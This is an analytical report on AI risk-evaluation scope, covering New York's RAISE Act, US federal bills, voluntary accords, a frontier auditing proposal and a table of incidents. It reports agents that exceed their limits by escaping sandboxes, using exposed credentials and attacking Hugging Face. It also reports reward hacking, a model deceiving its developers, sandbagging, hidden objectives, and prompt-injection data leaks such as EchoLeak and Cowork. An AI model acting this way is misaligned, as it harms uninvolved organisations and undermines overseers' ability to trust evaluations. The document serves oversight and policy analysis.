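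Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's law in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that version and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

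Copying California's list of risks makes compliance simpler for companies but adds very little to the chance that a failure is on somebody's list. In the hypothetical table of P(caught) = s × d × a, the second list likewise added very little because it copied the owner's.

New York differs in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can impose further reporting rules. From 2028 it can also recommend changes to the law, including any of its definitions. But the final act dropped the third-party audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

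### Voluntary federal arrangements and three bills

No US federal law defines which risks count for AI developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which risks the government tests for or who chose them.

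*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate, voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though the agreement remains nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

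The new controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", but these have not been fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies are due to hire auditors about a month before they finish the standards, and possibly before anyone settles what the controls should cover. Until the scope is settled, an auditor could propose a broad one, or a company could choose an auditor who wants a narrow one.

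*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give the government a larger role. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| Bill | Who would set the standards | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models |
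| MONITOR Act | A new regulator, through its evaluations | Independent verification organizations | Each advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own program of evaluations. Officials could presumably add a risk to that program without new legislation, which California's agencies can't do. FRONTIER would leave companies the most choice. Its original version, introduced in July, called for independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing and risk disclosure, the Foundation for American Innovation reports. None of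 the current bills would override stronger state laws.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and would see the results firsthand. The government could also require limits on how fast a company's models improve. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

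In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors examine a wider range of risks. The proposal, which has no legal force, covers four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior (including harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal), information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice.

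The proposed audits would examine the whole company because auditing one component can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion from treating part of the system as if it were the whole. They argue that risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and company governance interact. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, a test of the model could have measured its hacking ability accurately without revealing the weaknesses in the sandboxes or in OpenAI's response to warnings. An audit of only OpenAI's products would also have left out the unreleased model that was mainly responsible.

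The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- *Level 1* is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- *Level 2* requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. They recommend it as the next goal for the leading companies.
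- *Levels 3 and 4* aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Auditors could widen the scope of an audit if they found something unexpected, and could choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company selected. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor, which matters for the six companies that must hire one by the end of December.

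This is the most open-ended of these arrangements, but an auditor who notices a failure not covered by the company's policies, the law or industry practice still has no agreed standard to hold the company to.

### Emotional reliance under each definition

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a useful case for checking these definitions because OpenAI had known about the risk for years and still released GPT-5 without a finished test for it. Most of these laws and proposals didn't exist when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, so applying their definitions to this case is hypothetical.

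| Instrument | Would it require a test for emotional reliance? |
|---|---|
| EU Code | The company must consider public mental health, but may conclude that no test is needed |
| SB 53 | No |
| RAISE Act, first and final versions | No |
| Voluntary US accord | Unclear until someone defines the "critical areas" |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | It would depend on evaluations and standards that regulators have yet to write |
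| Frontier AI Auditing | It would be in scope, but no law requires the audit |

The state laws are the easiest to apply, and they exclude harm to a person who comes to depend on a chatbot over several months. That harm doesn't come from a single incident, and the chatbot hasn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime on its own or escaped anyone's control. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in a million of its 500 million users this way, that would be 500 people, ten times California's threshold for injuries, but the harm would still fall outside the definition.

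The EU Code is harder to apply. Harmful manipulation involves a strategic attempt to influence people, which probably excludes a model that learned flattery from thumbs-up ratings. The Code includes public mental health in its list of examples, so a signatory would at least have to consider it. The signatory could then argue that emotional reliance isn't specific to the most advanced models, since people had become dependent on Replika by 2020. A regulator could reply that more capable chatbots are more engaging and reach far more people. The chairs who led the drafting seem to favor a narrow reading, because they urged the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

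A signatory that had not run a test would still have to report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that its model had led to it. The company would also have to consider the incident when it next drew up its list. In this case, the Code would probably catch the failure only after it had hurt someone.

Other laws may cover what these leave out. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that states regulate companion chatbots separately from frontier developers. This division is reasonable, but a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can act as a companion even if its maker doesn't market it as one.

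### Arguments for short legal lists

A short list of risks makes clear what companies have to do. When Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a company has to prevent every foreseeable harm, it can't easily tell when it has tested enough, and a regulator can't easily prove that the company has tested too little.

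Longer lists also take more time and staff to test. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At that minimum, one team testing the four named risks in turn would need 80 business days, and the dozen other examples would add 240, about a working year. A company could hire more teams, but qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code has an exception for companies that can't find any. If time and staff are fixed, a longer list means shallower tests, so widening scope (s) could reduce detection (d).

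An earlier federal draft would have had government-licensed organizations audit developers, but the trade group NetChoice objected that this could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Enforceability is a weaker argument for the state laws than it seems, because deaths and financial losses are easy to count after a disaster, but companies have to forecast them beforehand and outsiders can rarely check the forecasts. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise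 less.

### Arguments against them

The main objection to a short list is that it leaves out harms that build up slowly or affect people one at a time. It may also draw attention away from them, as the ready-made scenarios did in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. Safety teams will probably get money more easily for tests the law requires. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened under SB 53.

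A second objection is that AI companies would set the thresholds and pass marks. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for mandatory standards set by the government instead of by AI companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. This would take those decisions away from the companies, but officials can overlook a failure too, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its own hacking tests.

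Legislators could keep the required list short and make somebody responsible for adding to it. The EU Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and a unit at the AI Office to watch for new developments. They warned that at the Commission "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". California already has a yearly review, and its legislature could extend that review to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

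## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anyone who updates a legislature's or company's list of risks has to judge which failures were foreseeable. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on this. In the last column below, "published warning" means that someone had publicly described the same failure, or a closely related one, before it happened.

| Case | Who set the scope | What failed | Kind of miss | Who found it | Published warning |
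|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy update | OpenAI | The model flattered users | Listed but untested, with testers' doubts set aside | Some testers, then users | Yes |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | Microsoft | A stranger's email could extract private data | Listed, but testing missed this route | Aim Labs | Yes, for the general attack |
| File leak in Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Hidden instructions could send out a user's files | Detected but not acted on | Johann Rehberger, then PromptArmor | Yes |
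| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI | Agents attacked an uninvolved company | Combination unlisted, conditions unrepresentative, alerts not acted on | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | In part |
| Claude's hacking tests | Anthropic and Irregular | Models attacked real organizations | Open connection listed but unchecked, behavior tested under unrepresentative conditions | Anthropic, months later | In part |
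| AISI's hacking tests | AISI | Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people | Unlisted in this form | AISI | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic and Apollo | The model deceived its developers | None, caught before release | Both | Yes |
| CoinRun experiment | Researchers | The agent ran past the coin | Unlisted, if the test copies the training levels | Researchers | Related ideas only |
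| Hidden-objective audit | Researchers, with blind auditors | One team of four missed the objective | Tested but not detected | The other three teams | Not applicable |
| Sandbagging audit | Researchers, who told the auditors the threat | Auditors misjudged four models of five | Tested but not detected | Researchers | Not applicable |

Warnings existed for most of the incidents, but the table can't show how often owners' lists fail. Nearly all of these incidents became public because something went wrong, while a failure that an owner lists, tests for and quietly fixes rarely makes the news. The early version of Opus 4 is one of the few cases here where a failure was caught, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic published Apollo's advice.

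The sandbagging audit doesn't fit any of the four kinds of miss, because the auditors tested for the listed failure and still got it wrong.

### Whether an independent list would have included each failure

After a failure, it's easy to find a document that seems to have predicted it. A fairer test is whether a list based only on what an outsider could have read beforehand would have led a tester to the right place. An entry such as "the model may misbehave" covers every incident in the table but doesn't help a tester decide where to look.

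In the case of the GPT-4o update, an independent author would very probably have included sycophancy in the threat model, because public sycophancy tests and OpenAI's own rules were available to read.

The leaks from office assistants were foreseeable to different degrees. By 2025 any competent security researcher would have listed prompt injection as a threat. EchoLeak's specific route was much harder to foresee, since Aim needed about three months of work on Copilot itself to find it. In the Cowork case, Rehberger had reported the flaw to Anthropic before the product came out, so there is no need to guess whether it could have been foreseen.

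For the Hugging Face breach, the answer depends heavily on which evidence counts. Before July, outsiders could read that models cheat on tests and that METR was worried about rogue agents inside AI companies. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped its sandbox. But Anthropic had instructed the model to try to escape, so the report was more a warning about what models can do than about what they will do unasked.

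Other evidence became public too late to be considered. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the security company Xbow once forgot to switch on its agent's guardrails during a lab test. The agent hacked into the target, then used stolen credentials to explore its Slack workspace and cloud accounts. This happened seven months before the breach became public, but Xbow seems to have talked about it only afterwards, so nobody outside the company could have put it on a list in June.

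Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August said agents leaving their test environments was nothing new. They may be right, but people often overestimate how predictable something was once it has happened. One of the three outside investigators of the breach wrote an essay on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

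The best warnings were in OpenAI's private records. OpenAI reports that on May 8, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task attacked the shared software service to try to get online. Five days later, another agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On May 26, agents found six more exposed credentials, created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity is connected to the July breach.

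An independent author with only public sources would probably have listed an agent that escapes its sandbox to finish a task. That entry might have been enough, because protecting against such an escape already requires a closed internet connection and close monitoring. The same author probably wouldn't have listed hundreds of agents working together to attack another company, which OpenAI calls the first known case of its kind. An author with the May records might even have listed the target. For this incident, access to the owner's data would have mattered more than independence from the owner.

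An independent list of possible failures in Claude's hacking tests would probably have included an accidental internet connection, but it's less likely to have included a model continuing after it encounters evidence that its target is real.

AISI's incident is better evidence than any of these guesses because AISI was an independent organization with its own list. An independent organization can evidently leave out a failure that has just been in the news. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) dates AISI's tests to July 25–28. OpenAI had announced on July 21 that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, as soon as it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, but didn't announce this until a week later. So AISI was running agents with internet access four days after a prominent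 public warning, and it still "did not anticipate" what they would do.

### Four ways to be independent

An evaluator can be independent of the owner in choosing the scope, running the tests, getting paid or publishing the results, but few arrangements make the evaluator independent in all four.

| Arrangement | Scope | Testing | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI set the dates, and both agreed on the questions | METR and Redwood, using OpenAI's data | None, apart from free computing credits | METR, with redactions by OpenAI |
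| Apollo's tests of Opus 4 | Largely Apollo | Apollo | Anthropic hired Apollo | Anthropic, in its system card |
| AISI's hacking tests | AISI | AISI | UK government | AISI |
| Auditors under the voluntary US accord | Not yet settled | Outside auditors | The companies | Not yet settled |

METR's investigation shows why the differences matter, because refusing payment couldn't make up for the limits on its scope. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7–13. The agreed dates began on June 26, but METR (2026) also says the investigation focused mostly on that one week. The investigators therefore spent most of their effort on what the agents did after OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27. They also had no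 mandate to examine how OpenAI investigated the incident.

(The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's findings, was assisting the company's lawyers.)

Control over publication also affects what readers can assess. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the agents received. Faulty prompts contributed to the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, but without OpenAI's prompt, readers can't judge whether a faulty prompt contributed to its incident too.

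### What developers and outsiders report

The cases above are few and unusual. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison, covering 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each on seven topics from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evaluation was reported, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means results with little explanation of the method, and 3 means enough detail to understand the result.

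Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. Coverage by topic is more informative than these averages. Each third-party result in the table is an evaluation of one model in one source.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
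| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders cover a lot that developers leave out, such as bias. But about half of third-party results concern sensitive content, which is also the topic developers cover most often. The two groups' priorities partly overlap, so a second list adds less. Outsiders had no results on labor, because only developers know whom they employ and on what terms.

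The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference in quality. A developer's report scores 0 on any topic it skips, but Reuel and colleagues searched for outside work topic by topic, so outsiders who skipped a topic were not scored on it. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from that search, and such papers tend to explain their methods. If one counts only the topics that a release report mentions, the developers' average rises to roughly 1.7, still well below 2.64, judging from the scores and missing entries in the study's appendix.

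The study also measures what companies publish, which may be less than what they test. One interviewee said companies report nothing about environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Withholding results would make the owner's list look shorter than it is, whereas skipping evaluations would actually shorten it. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR, AISI and Apollo because these mostly cover other risks, so the results provide little evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities or deception.

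### A randomized trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

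- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund. It was about $900, nearly twice what plants usually paid.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the usual system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the independent engineers reported 59%. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

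The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect.

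The trial varied who assigned, paid and checked auditors, but not who set the scope of the audits. The regulations specified which pollutants every auditor had to measure, so auditors under either system would have missed a pollutant that was not on the list. In the formula P(caught) = s × d × a, the trial held s constant and raised d, because more violations reached the regulator. It probably raised a as well, since the plants reduced their pollution.

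The lesson from the Gujarat audits applies most obviously to the voluntary US accord, under which AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants did. An AI auditor's accuracy would be harder to check, because an engineer can return to the same chimney and repeat a reading, while two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. AI audits also share a weakness with the Gujarat audits, since a model that recognizes a test can behave better during it, just as the plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run more cleanly on those days.

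### Other explanations for the misses

An incomplete list isn't the only possible reason for these failures, and a longer list would not fix all the others.

Some of these failures went untested for lack of knowledge. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test machines were offline. The agents that reached Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws in the software service. Slack's staff seem not to have understood how a public message could affect what an assistant did with private ones. An outsider's list of threats helps if the outsider knows more than the owner, as PromptArmor did about Slack AI. But AISI knew no more than Anthropic about how Mythos 5 would behave.

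Time pressure is a plausible factor in almost every case but is hard to document. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentions no deadline and attributes the decision to good results from users. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it shut down the compromised software service, and it launched GPT-5 without a finished test for emotional dependency. Both decisions look hurried, but that doesn't prove a deadline caused them. The clearest evidence comes from the red-teaming exercises in which people short of time kept returning to easy harms. If time was the main problem, a longer list of things to test could make it worse.

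Poor test conditions are one explanation that fits the GPT-4o update, the Hugging Face breach, Claude's hacking tests and the CoinRun experiment. In each, the test relied on the same assumption as the system or the training behind it, for example that people approve of what is good for them. An outsider may remove that assumption by building a separate test, but not by just adding items to a list.

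*Overridden results.* In the GPT-4o update, the breach and the release of Cowork, the owner had evidence of a problem and went ahead. OpenAI says of the breach that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. This account is generous to the company, because its responders had correctly traced the June 27 alert to agents moving through the network, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also notes. They needed hindsight only to see how much the activity mattered.

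One way to separate these explanations is to imagine that each owner had received a perfect list of risks beforehand. The list would have repeated a risk that staff were already discussing for the GPT-4o update, and a risk already reported to Anthropic for Cowork. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would have learned from it that agents given an impossible task in their hacking tests might attack outsiders. Even then, somebody would have had to take that risk seriously enough to close the connection to outside systems.

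### The limits of outside testers

Access is the most obvious limit. METR read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved in the breach, while OpenAI searched millions of runs for misaligned behavior. The original plan gave METR two days on site, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, but the team needed six.

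Outsiders can also share the owner's assumptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one partner built the tests behind all four of Claude's incidents. That partner, Irregular, was as mistaken as Anthropic about the internet connection. Hiring Irregular as an outside tester would probably not have protected another developer from this mistake.

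Good outside work costs money. Duflo and colleagues had to pay auditors almost double the usual price to measure a few well-understood pollutants. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate one incident at one company.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose an outsider adds 50 possible failures, and the model has two of them. If each test catches a real failure 90% of the time and reports an absent one 5% of the time, the owner can expect 1.8 real findings and 2.4 false ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but the auditors in the sandbagging experiment did worse, since they wrongly suspected all three honest models. An owner who gets mostly false alarms may start to ignore outsiders' reports, which would lower a.

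Outsiders have blind spots too. METR's report on rogue agents, for example, covered fewer threats than Anthropic's own list. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders concentrate on popular models, mostly from the US and China, so a hospital that uses a less well-known model may find no independent tests of it.

### What owners can see and fix

Owners have records of what their models do in training and in use. OpenAI reread its training records after the breach and discovered that cheating had increased during the runs that led up to it. In one case an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it, and earned a reward, which reinforced the behavior. METR's investigators couldn't have found this pattern, because earlier incidents from training were outside their scope.

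Owners can also act immediately. On July 20, in the first hours of its response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. Aim Labs could only report EchoLeak and wait for Microsoft to fix it.

These advantages depend on someone looking, and Anthropic overlooked its own January incident for months.
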